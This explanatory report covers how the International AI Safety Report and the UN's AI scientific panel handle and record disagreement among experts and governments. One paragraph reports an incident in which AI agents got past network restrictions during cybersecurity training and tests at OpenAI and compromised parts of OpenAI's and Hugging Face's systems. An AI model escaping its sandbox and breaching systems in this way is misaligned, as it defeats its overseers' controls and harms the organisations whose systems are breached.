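# How International AI Risk Assessments Handle and Record Disagreement

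## What are the international AI risk assessments, and what does consensus mean in them?

Two international projects produce expert assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. These assessments weigh existing research to inform policymakers but do not recommend policies. The older is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a series that governments agreed to support in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it throughout. The newer is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), whose forty members the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Both deal mainly with general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can perform a wide variety of tasks.

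The experts who write and review international AI risk assessments disagree about how large the risks are. How much a reader can infer from a published assessment depends on who took part, whom they represented and what their agreement meant.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, including ministers, industry leaders and academics. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants saw misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. They differed on which risks to put first, and some suggested that harms to democracy, human rights and equality were urgent too. All the countries present welcomed a British initiative for a "State of the Science" report on frontier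 AI, the most capable models of the day. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group.

The rules of procedure, which date from February 2024, give the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and content, including the wording (UK Government, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). The Chair appoints the writing group, which drafts the text, and the senior advisers, who direct and support the writers. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which gives the Chair feedback on drafts and should meet at least twice for each report. A secretariat convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. An adviser who still disagrees at the end can have the objection noted.

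An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reports 75 contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The first full edition followed in January 2025 under the present name, with 100 experts and a further adviser nominated by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither industry nor governments influenced the content, although industry and civil society gave input during the review and government nominees sat on the advisory panel. The UK agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the series has a suitable long-term international home. The secretariat is still in the UK's AI Security Institute, with help from Mila, the Montreal research institute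 that Bengio founded.

Two shorter Key Updates appeared between the annual editions. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced the first in October 2025 (*First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*) and the second in November (*Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*).

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was published in February 2026 and is the most recent. More than thirty people wrote it. Subject experts reviewed early drafts, and then the advisory panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) reviewed a consolidated draft. The edition covers "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included.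 One stated reason was to complement the UN panel's work. The narrower scope removes some of the earlier disagreement about which risks to include, and it concentrates the text on questions where, as Bengio's foreword acknowledges, uncertainty is high.

Each participating government nominates one adviser. The July 2025 membership list, in the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, included a deputy general counsel from the US Department of Commerce, the chief scientific adviser of the British department that commissioned the series, the chief technology officer of Sony Group for Japan, and university professors for Brazil and India. It is not entirely clear whom the advisers speak for. The notice describes them as representatives who are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, but the 2026 edition states that its text does not necessarily reflect the views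 of individual advisers or of the governments that supported it. A nomination therefore does not commit a government to the findings. The February 2024 rules do not specify whether an adviser should offer a personal scientific judgement or a ministry's position, and a serving official may find it hard to separate the two.

### The UN panel

The idea for a UN panel came from an advisory group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, and governments took it up in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, created the panel on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for forty members who serve for three years in their personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add thematic briefs.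 Their remit covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks, but excludes military uses.

Governments have less control over the membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI than they do in the Safety Report. The Secretary-General ran an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries according to the panel's *FAQ*. He then recommended a single list of forty names to the General Assembly. Governments could nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General had to give those nominations due consideration, but no government had a seat of its own to fill. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees. Members do not represent any country once they are appointed.

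Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity but can have outside ties. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists people who work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, alongside a large group of academics. To address these ties, the resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and to keep doing so after appointment.

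At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, ahead of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an intergovernmental meeting in Geneva. The report covers much more ground than the Safety Report now does, with findings on health, education, agriculture, culture and child safety as well as security and the control of AI systems. A secretariat under the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports the panel, but the UN does not review or approve the findings.

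The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since published one thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, in what it calls an advance unedited version. The brief examines an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) got past network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. The agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief reviews safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

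The two bodies share several people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, India's adviser to the Safety Report on the July 2025 list, is a member of the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, are also members. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee on the same list, coordinates the panel's secretariat. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

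### Consensus, unanimity and majority

A group can adopt a text by unanimity, majority rule or consensus, and an outsider can infer different things about the members' views from each. Unanimity means that every member agrees with the text. Under majority rule, the larger side of a vote prevails, so a text can pass despite firm objections. Consensus means that the members accept the text or do not block it. A member who finds a sentence too strong or too weak can let it stand because the whole seems good enough or because the point is not worth arguing over. Members can therefore privately disagree with a good deal of a consensus text, and the text alone does not show how much.

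The General Assembly used two of these methods on the same subject within six months. It adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the forty members. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The vote produced a public list of objectors, which the August decision had not. The adoption by consensus does not show whether the American position hardened later or the United States already had doubts in August and chose not to press them.

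The Chair and the secretariat of the Safety Report must seek consensus among the advisers, but the report can be published without it, and no adviser holds a veto. The rules do not define consensus, and resolution 79/325 does not contain the word. The UN panel describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" that does not require any member to endorse every point.

Both bodies use "consensus" to mean agreement among researchers at large as well as agreement among panel members. Under the Safety Report's rules, the writers are to state clearly where "expert consensus" exists among researchers, and the Chair is to seek consensus among the members of the advisory panel. The preliminary report describes the UN panel's task as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements", and then refers to consensus among the panel's own forty members. The two kinds of consensus can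 easily differ, since a panel could fully agree that researchers are split, or could itself be split over whether researchers agree.

### Disagreement among researchers, panel members and governments

The September brief describes a disagreement among researchers: some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction a plausible outcome of AI, while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely". It adds that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage, arguing that companies' liability for misconduct is reason enough to act and that the panel did not need to rely on a contested scenario. Because the passage only reports what other people believe, all forty panel members could sign it, whether they feared extinction or thought the idea absurd.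 It therefore reveals nothing about the balance of opinion on the panel.

Disagreement within the group that produces an assessment is harder to observe. The interim Safety Report of May 2024 states that its 75 contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major," and names capabilities, risks and ways of reducing risk as the subjects. The statement does not identify who disagreed or how many held each position. The report also includes a page near the end under the heading "Differing views".

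Governments can disagree about whether an assessment should exist at all, as the American vote of February 2026 shows. AP (2026) reported that the United States objected strongly, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, an account from the UN's regional information centre, summarised the objection raised at the meeting as one of mandate overreach. The panel had not yet met or published anything, so the objection cannot have concerned a scientific finding. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, both Americans, are members of the panel despite the objection.

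Similarly, the United States had a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel in July 2025 but is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the February 2026 edition. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and MIT still helped to write that edition or served as its senior advisers. Whether a government nominated an adviser is therefore poor evidence of whether that country's scientists agree with the findings.

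## What happens when an adviser to the International AI Safety Report disagrees?

An adviser who objects to a draft of the Safety Report can argue for a change. If the Chair decides against it, the adviser can ask for the disagreement to be noted in the published text. The only known notes are two short entries in the interim edition of May 2024, both from the same adviser. Neither later full edition lists a page of differing views in its table of contents. The procedure for such notes formally covered only the interim and January 2025 editions, so advisers to the 2026 edition may not have had the option.

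### The rules of February 2024

The UK Government's principles and procedures contain 33 numbered paragraphs. Five of them largely determine what becomes of an objection.

Paragraph 8 requires the writers to objectively describe disagreement among researchers at large and explain "where and why" it exists. They therefore have to explain what divides the researchers, such as two readings of the same experiment, and not just report that experts disagree. But the duty does not extend to disagreement on the advisory panel, so if an adviser holds a view that hardly anyone has published, the writers can leave it out and still comply.

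Paragraph 17 gives the Chair the final say over wording, which matters most when an adviser objects to the report's tone, meaning the impression that its wording, order and emphasis leave. Advisers can support a factual objection by pointing to a study that the writers missed or misread, but an objection to tone rests only on their judgement, and the Chair's judgement prevails. The secretariat also has some influence over tone, because its role under paragraph 30 includes advising the Chair on making the report suitable for a policy audience.

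The rules cover disagreement in paragraphs 31 to 33, under the heading "Dispute management". The Chair and the secretariat must first work towards consensus among the advisers, but the rules do not specify a vote, threshold or deadline. If the panel's meetings do not produce consensus, the Chair decides on the substance of the differing views and does not have to give reasons. The advisers then receive a near-final version of the report, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix.

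Advisers "will be offered" this option, so on a plain reading the Chair cannot withhold it. But the rules do not specify who drafts a note, how long it may be, or whether the Chair may edit or answer it. A note is part of the report, and the Chair makes the final decision on the report's wording. If an adviser and the Chair disagreed over a note's wording, each could cite a paragraph of the rules in support.

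Only members of the advisory panel have the right to add a note recording their dissent. The writers and senior advisers share credit for the report under paragraph 20 but do not have this right. As a result, more than half of the 75 contributors to the interim edition had no formal way to record dissent. A writer who disagreed with a chapter could argue with colleagues, accept the result or leave the group.

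### An objection on its way from draft to print

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "AI agents will make serious cyberattacks much more common within two years" (an invented example), and one adviser thinks the evidence shows only that this could happen.

The adviser raises the objection at a panel meeting or in comments on the draft, and the secretariat collates it with everyone else's. The writers might change "will" to "could", which satisfies the adviser, but readers never learn that anyone asked for the change. Or they might apply paragraph 8 and write that researchers disagree about how quickly attacks will grow, giving the reasons on each side. Readers then learn that researchers are divided, but not that the panel was too.

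If one adviser finds a sentence too strong and another finds it too mild, the writers may conclude that the balance is about right and leave the sentence unchanged.

When the writers keep the sentence, the Chair and the secretariat look for wording that all the advisers can accept, perhaps "will probably". The adviser may accept that or drop the point to save time and goodwill for a more important argument about another chapter. The published report doesn't show either decision.

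If the adviser persists, the Chair decides. The rules do not provide for a vote, so the Chair could side with one adviser against all the others, or overrule most of the panel. Suppose the Chair keeps the original sentence, including the word "will". When the near-final version arrives, the adviser must either let the sentence stand or ask for a note. The Chair has already decided by then, so a note is mainly for the readers. But the prospect of one may have given the Chair a reason to compromise earlier.

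If an adviser objects but doesn't ask for a note, nobody outside the process can tell. There are therefore at least as many objections as notes, and possibly many more.

### The two entries of May 2024

The interim edition has a section headed "Differing views" on page 86, after the conclusion and a note from the Chair and just before the glossary. A short introduction describes the procedure. The two numbered entries that follow are both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, who was then at Science Foundation Ireland. None of the other 31 panel members has an entry.

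In the first entry, recorded in Bengio's interim edition, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report describes the future of AI as not predetermined, but he worried that its language could still leave the impression that humanity's outlook is bleak whatever people do, and that this could undermine the report's impact on policymakers. The entry contains no evidence for its judgement about the text or its prediction about readers, and either could be right without the other.

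The second entry is a list of requests for future editions. Seoighe wanted an assessment of how generative AI affects society in areas such as the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes. He asked for a "socio-technical" perspective as well as a technical one, which means also studying the people and institutions around a system. He wanted the report to cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce societal risks. He also asked for coverage of human rights assessments and their role in reducing risks before developers build and deploy AI systems, and considered their absence a significant omission.

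The request about regulation came close to the limits of the report's mandate. Paragraph 11 of the rules requires neutrality on policy issues and forbids policy recommendations. The writers could still describe what different regulators do, but not rank their approaches.

Neither entry disputes a specific finding, such as the level of a capability, the interpretation of a study or the likelihood of a risk. The page records almost none of the disagreements over capabilities, risks and ways of reducing risk that the contributors acknowledge elsewhere in the same edition. A reader who relied on the page alone would conclude that the experts differed over tone and coverage and agreed on nearly everything else, which the edition's conclusion contradicts.

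The page also does not identify the passages that Seoighe found too negative, or show whether other advisers shared his view or whether the writers had already toned the draft down in response to him. It includes no reply from the Chair. Both entries are in the clipped third person of meeting minutes ("Noted concern that"), so they may be the secretariat's summary and not his own words.

Bengio's note on the two preceding pages touches on some of the same matters but does not answer Seoighe. He wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him, and that the short time available had left many important issues unaddressed or only briefly covered, which may account for some of the gaps in Seoighe's list. His examples of topics that the next edition should treat in more detail were the global "AI divide", which keeps people around the world from benefiting equally from AI,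 and AI's effects on the environment, but not education or human rights assessments. He left the wider choice of improvements to the contributing experts.

### What became of Seoighe's requests

By January 2025, Seoighe was satisfied with the report's treatment of human rights. He told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that Ireland had objected to how earlier drafts treated fundamental rights, and that the team in the UK had addressed the point in later versions. He said the aim was to make sure the report referred to the impact on individuals and their rights, and called this "only one small part" of the Irish contribution.

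The change in the text is also small. In the UK Government's January 2025 edition, a table of 26 risk management practices gives the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the European Union's AI Act as its example of impact assessments. The edition also criticises a "build-then-test" culture in AI and notes that developers often do not analyse risks before a system is finished. That is close to Seoighe's point about acting before deployment, although it concerns risks in general. He had originally asked for an account of why rights assessments matter and what they can do. The table entry falls well short of that, but it supplies the reference he later described as the goal.

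His other requests had mixed results. The January 2025 contents list includes the manipulation of public opinion, which the interim edition had already covered, but has no section on education. The chapter on managing risks is still called "Technical approaches to risk management", although it has a section on societal challenges and describes how the AI Act sorts systems into four tiers of risk. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, drops "technical" from the chapter's title and adds sections on institutional challenges and on building societal resilience. These changes bring the report closer to the broader view Seoighe wanted, though education still has no section of its own.

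The 2026 edition, by contrast, leaves human rights largely outside its scope. Bengio and colleagues note that the Bletchley Declaration recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but they leave these broader concerns to other assessments, including the UN panel's. The Irish experts had been particularly vocal about human rights, and Seoighe had reported success a year earlier.

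The tone is harder to assess, since nobody has published a list of changes made in response to his complaint, but comparing the two conclusions, which share much of their wording, gives some indication. The interim edition introduced its passage on human choice with "Nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". The January 2025 edition replaced this with the more direct "AI does not happen to us; choices made by people determine its future." Both editions name mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control over AI among the worst outcomes, but the later one drops the "even" from the interim edition's "or even humanity losing control". The later conclusion no longer invokes the precautionary principle, and it adds that some experts think such risks are decades away, while others expect severe dangers within a few years.

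The January 2025 edition also opens with an explanatory page that the interim edition did not have. According to this page, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective most of the time and in most applications, and the report does not try to assess all of AI's benefits.

These changes go a small way toward what Seoighe asked for. The list of worst outcomes is the same, and so is the overall finding that the future of general-purpose AI is "remarkably uncertain". The writers may have been responding to Seoighe or to other reviewers who made the same point, or an editor may have preferred the new wording. In the January 2025 interview, Seoighe described the report's purpose as examining what can go wrong. He was not withdrawing his objection, which was to the language of the interim edition, not its choice of subject.

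### The record in later editions

Neither the January 2025 report nor the 2026 report lists a page of differing views in its contents. In the 2025 list, a list of acronyms, a glossary and the references come straight after the conclusion, and the 2026 list is similar. The rules also allow dissent in footnotes, which a contents list would not show, so this does not quite prove that nobody dissented in print. The opening pages of the two Key Updates of late 2025 describe the panel's role and mention no differing view, though a later page might.

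| Edition | Advisory panel | Differing views | "Technical feedback only" | Blanket disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 30 countries, EU, UN | Two entries, both by Seoighe | No | "does not represent" |
| Full, January 2025 | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | No page in contents list | No | "does not represent" |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | No mention in opening pages | Yes | "does not represent" |
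| Second Key Update, November 2025 | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | No mention in opening pages | Yes | "does not necessarily represent" |
| Full, February 2026 | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD | No page in contents list | Yes | "does not necessarily represent" |

The last column shows how each edition words its blanket disclaimer. The disclaimer separates the text from its contributors' views without identifying who disagrees or about what, so an adviser can disown any sentence without objecting to it. Up to October 2025, it states that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, the individual contributors or the supporting governments, which is odd because the Chair has the final decision on every word. The UK Government's Second Key Update softened this to "does not necessarily represent", and the 2026 edition kept that wording.

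The January 2025 edition also repeats, in its opening pages and conclusion, the interim edition's statement that the contributors still disagree. The opening pages of the 2026 edition describe a diverse group of experts and a structured review, but do not mention any disagreement among the contributors.

### Which rules apply now?

Paragraph 15 of the February 2024 rules limits everything below it to "the first two iterations of the first report", which were the interim edition and the January 2025 edition. The provisions below it include the Chair's final decision, the search for consensus and the option of a note. The duty to report disagreement among researchers is in paragraph 8, so the limit doesn't apply to it. On a literal reading, the 2026 edition still had to describe disagreement in the field but no longer had to offer advisers the option of a note.

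Paragraph 14 anticipates the gap by stating that the principles and procedures should be reviewed and updated before further reports. It is unclear whether this happened. The UK Government's official page for the rules records one update between February 2024 and July 2025, which changed only the list of panel members. The page refers to the second full edition as forthcoming, and its description of the 2024 document states that dissenting views can be noted in the report. This suggests that the option was still open, while the document itself suggests that it ended with the January 2025 edition.

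The secretariat may have kept using the old procedure out of habit, or the Chair and the advisers may have agreed on new rules without publishing them. That would fit poorly with the principle in paragraph 3 that the process should be open and publicly known.

The 2026 edition briefly describes its own process. Reviewers comment on a consolidated draft, and the writers and the Chair consider the feedback and "incorporate it where appropriate". The same process applies to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The description does not mention a search for consensus, a near-final version for the panel or the option of a note. By this account, an adviser's comment has the same formal standing as a company's.

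### What "technical feedback only" changes

The January 2025 edition only names the advisers and the bodies that nominated them. In October 2025 the UK Government's First Key Update added that the advisers' panel "provided technical feedback only", and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The Second Key Update and the 2026 edition use the same words.

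On a strict reading, this narrows what an adviser may object to. Saying that the writers have misread a benchmark is a technical comment, but saying that the report is too gloomy, or that it should discuss human rights assessments, arguably is not. Both of Seoighe's entries might then have fallen outside the panel's role, which would have left the page of differing views empty in 2024 as well.

A looser reading is that the sentence about policy protects governments. Officials on the panel may worry that being linked to the report will look like support for regulation, and the sentence addresses that worry. The surrounding text fits this reading better. All three publications still describe the panel as advising the Chair "on the content of the Report", a phrase from the 2024 rules that is not limited to technical matters. The Chair made the final decisions on the text before the change and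 still does, so the advisers' formal power over it is probably much the same.

The larger change is that readers can now infer less from an adviser's silence. In May 2024, each of the 32 members was due to see a near-final version and have the chance to note a differing view. Thirty-one noted none, which was weak evidence that they found the text acceptable. There is no published sign that advisers to the 2026 edition had the same chance, and their stated task was to give feedback. Readers can therefore infer very little about what, say, the Brazilian or Japanese adviser thought from the absence of a note.

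Publicity for the series has tended to describe a larger role for the panel than the rules give it. The UK government's web page for the interim edition describes the work as "overseen" by the panel, although the panel could only advise. The press release for the second full edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes it as "backed by" the panel. This suggests that the panel approved the result, but people who gave technical feedback on a draft did not necessarily approve anything, and the edition's disclaimer separates the text from their views.

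### The United States and the 2026 edition

Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce represented the United States on the advisory panel for the first two editions. When the 2026 edition came out without an American nominee, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. He said the Americans had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

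It is not entirely clear what the United States refused to do, because the published rules do not ask governments to sign or endorse the report. "Signing" may have meant little more than agreeing to be listed as a nominating country.

The reason is also unknown. The American government may have disliked something in the text, or it may equally have been avoiding international commitments in general, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. American officials gave feedback on earlier versions, but this does not show whether they criticised the findings or whether the writers rejected any of their comments.

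Seoighe stayed on the panel and explained what he disliked in an objection under his own name, so readers can compare his complaint with the text. They can't do this for the United States, which withdrew its support without publishing an objection. The withdrawal was also a government's decision rather than an expert's, and an American adviser could have privately agreed with every chapter.

A country that withdraws also no longer has a panel member who could note a differing view. If the United States did object to particular findings, its withdrawal made readers less likely to find out which ones.

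### Why so few objections are on record

The advisers may have mostly agreed with the text. The repeated statement that the contributors continue to disagree is compatible with this, because in January 2025 it covered 96 experts, including the writers and senior advisers, and would be true even if all 33 members of the advisory panel had agreed. Complete agreement is hard to believe, though, on a panel that ranged from computer scientists to ministry officials. It seems more likely that they found the text acceptable than that they all believed it.

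The drafting process may also have dealt with objections before the final stage. Seoighe's interview is direct evidence that this happened at least once. Ireland objected to drafts, the team changed the text, and he considered the matter settled. If other objections went the same way, the lack of notes in January 2025 is a sign that the procedure worked. But this is a single case, described by one of the people involved, and the objection was easy to meet because a reference to human rights takes only a line. An adviser who thought the whole discussion of loss of control was exaggerated would have been much harder to satisfy.

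Some disagreement may never have reached the panel. Seoighe described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts and named three of them: Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University. Leavy later became a senior adviser to the January 2025 edition. If other advisers collected comments the same way, each had to decide which to pass on, and experts who disagreed with their own country's adviser had no entry of their own.

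Advisers may also have felt that dissenting was not worth the trouble. The January 2025 panel included officials from ministries or departments in Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United States, among others. Readers could easily mistake a printed objection from one of these officials for a government's position, and the official might need permission to make it. The objection would also achieve little for the adviser, because the blanket disclaimer already frees every adviser from responsibility for the text. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the advisers' incentives, and only they could confirm that it affected what they did.

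Time pressure could have increased or reduced the number of notes. The contributors to the interim edition had about six months from commission to publication. A hurried review leaves more disagreements unresolved, which should produce more notes, but it also gives advisers less time to find sentences they object to and draft a response.

The lapse of the procedure cannot explain why the January 2025 edition's contents list has no page of differing views, because the February 2024 rules still applied. For the 2026 edition, the lapse is a serious possible explanation, as are the panel's narrower description and the departure of a government that might have objected.

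Readers cannot tell from the published evidence whether advisers agreed, reached a compromise or were reluctant to dissent in public, because all three produce a report without notes. The advisers' comments on the drafts and the writers' responses would make this much clearer. The secretariat collates the comments for each edition, but the rules do not require it to publish them.

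## How does the UN panel treat disagreement among its forty members?

A member of the UN panel who objects to its report can decline to approve the text and have the disagreement stated at the end. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, described this option to governments in June 2026 and said nobody had used it for the preliminary report. The panel does not appear to have published this procedure or any other rules for settling disagreements. The report contains only a disclaimer about the members' agreement, which does not show how much they disagreed.

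### What resolution 79/325 leaves open

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 sets out who sits on the panel and what they must produce, but it does not specify a quorum, a voting rule, who has the final say on wording, or what happens when a member objects. A June 2025 negotiating draft from the General Assembly has the same gaps, so they do not seem to be the result of a last-minute cut. Under the resolution, members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and can add up to three vice-chairs. They may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Candidates must commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing.

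Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments adopted a vague text, with no process for defining rules of procedure, because they could not agree on detailed principles. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

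At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states sets the rules for handling disagreement. Oweke argues that the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own, without guidance from governments or the resolution.

Governments could have required a decision rule and left the details to the experts. The EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a regulation on the expert panel that supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act, does this by requiring the experts to adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with their secretariat. Those rules must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a text typically passes unless someone objects by a deadline.

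### What the co-chairs told governments

Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the preliminary report came out. The European Union asked how the panel adjudicates scientific disagreements and how the report would reflect them, and the United Kingdom asked a similar question. The co-chairs' answers in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) are the fullest public account of the procedure, though they come from an automatic transcript that may contain errors.

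The members divided the work among seven thematic working groups and agreed unanimously that every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. At a meeting in Madrid in April, the panel formed a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent editorial decisions. The editorial group met weekly, and any member could attend. A member with an objection could raise it in a working group, at the weekly meeting of the whole panel or with the editorial group. Members with more time for meetings probably had more influence on the wording.

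People outside the panel also worked on the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits three people from the United Nations University with editing and drafting support, and lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. The editors answered to the panel on content and language. The British delegate asked how panellists and non-panellists shared the drafting, and whether the panel would publish its methodology. The co-chairs did not address either question directly at the meeting.

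In Madrid, according to Bengio, the members discussed what to do if one of them disagreed with a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would have time at the end to read the full text and give it a "go/no-go". If a member disagreed, the report would say so at the end, but no single member could veto the majority's view. Bengio said that the panel had negotiated its differences, so the situation had not arisen, and that the option of recording a disagreement remained open.

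The UN panel's members have a stronger position than the advisers to the Safety Report, whose Chair makes the final decision. All forty are authors and can dissent, and the co-chairs cannot overrule a majority. But the go/no-go decision applies to the whole text, and Bengio did not explain whether a member could approve the report and still dissent from one finding. If not, a member who rejects three sentences must either accept them or publicly break with 39 colleagues, and most people would accept them. The lack of dissent therefore suggests that nobody objected strongly enough to dissent publicly, but it is weak evidence that there were no smaller disagreements.

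Ressa told the same meeting that any member could challenge wording, add evidence or register that they could not support a particular wording, and that "dissent stays visible". The published report contains no such dissent, so she may have meant that it stays visible to other members during drafting.

The co-chairs also described the threshold for agreement differently. Bengio said that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to points on which "there's a sufficient majority that agrees". He did not specify how large a majority was sufficient; if a bare majority was enough, as many as nineteen members could have rejected a given finding. According to the United Nations transcript of a press briefing on 1 July, Ressa called the report's contents "the minimum we all agree on", although the report's disclaimer suggests that the forty members did not agree on everything in it.

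Ressa described the report on both occasions as the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She reasoned that forty scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Her description fits members who wanted stronger warnings. But negotiation also removes the views of members who think the risks are exaggerated, and for them the published text may be closer to the most concern they would accept. The panel has not published who gave way or on which findings, so readers cannot tell which group compromised more. Ressa did say that differences between nations were not the hardest part, and that the debate ranged "from risks to opportunities".

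### What the disclaimer conceals

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to document consensus and disagreements and identify the most urgent gaps in knowledge. Its preliminary report does some of this for researchers at large. For example, it lists areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI's effects on individual tasks will add up to higher productivity across whole economies. The report does not do the same for the panel's own members. It has no section on differing views, and its account of the process mentions a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones, but not the go/no-go.

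According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point" in it. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

A simple calculation shows how little a reader can learn from this. Suppose an assessment contains 200 findings, and each member has a 99% chance of accepting each one, independently of the other findings and the other members. These invented numbers describe a panel that agrees about almost everything. The chance that a given member accepts all 200 findings is 0.99^200, or about 13%. On average, only about five of the forty members would accept the whole report. The other 35 would each reject at least one finding, but usually no more than three.

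The table shows how the result changes with the level of agreement.

| Probability that a member accepts a given finding | Average number of members who accept all 200 | Average number of findings with at least one objector |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 33 of 40 | 8 |
| 99% | 5 of 40 | 66 |
| 95% | Almost none | 174 |

The panel could print the same disclaimer in all three cases. The panel could also print it if all forty members endorsed every word, because the disclaimer describes only what the panel expects of its members.

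The disclaimer also doesn't show how objections are distributed. If the forty members accepted 99% of 200 findings on average, they would raise about 80 objections in total. If these were spread randomly, few findings would have more than two objectors, and a government could safely ignore the objections. But there would also be 80 objections if the same sixteen members rejected five findings and all forty accepted the other 195. If those five findings were the ones on loss of control, a government would want to know that two-fifths of the panel rejected them.

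Real disagreement is probably closer to the second case, because a member who doubts one finding about loss of control is likely to doubt related findings too. A short note listing the five disputed findings and the number of objectors would let readers tell the two cases apart, even without names.

### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab in Sweden argued that it had not established the panel's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel had a mandate to document disagreement but presented a "smoothed broad consensus". They expect forty experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and think much of the panel's value lies in making contested questions visible. Virginia Dignum was herself a member of the UN advisory body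 that recommended creating the panel.

The researchers misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that each of the forty members rejects something. The actual wording means only that members do not have to endorse every point. In the example with 99% acceptance, about five members would endorse every point, which is consistent with the panel's wording but not with the misquotation. The misquotation makes the panel sound more divided than the disclaimer implies, but it does not affect the researchers' main complaint that readers cannot see where the members differ.

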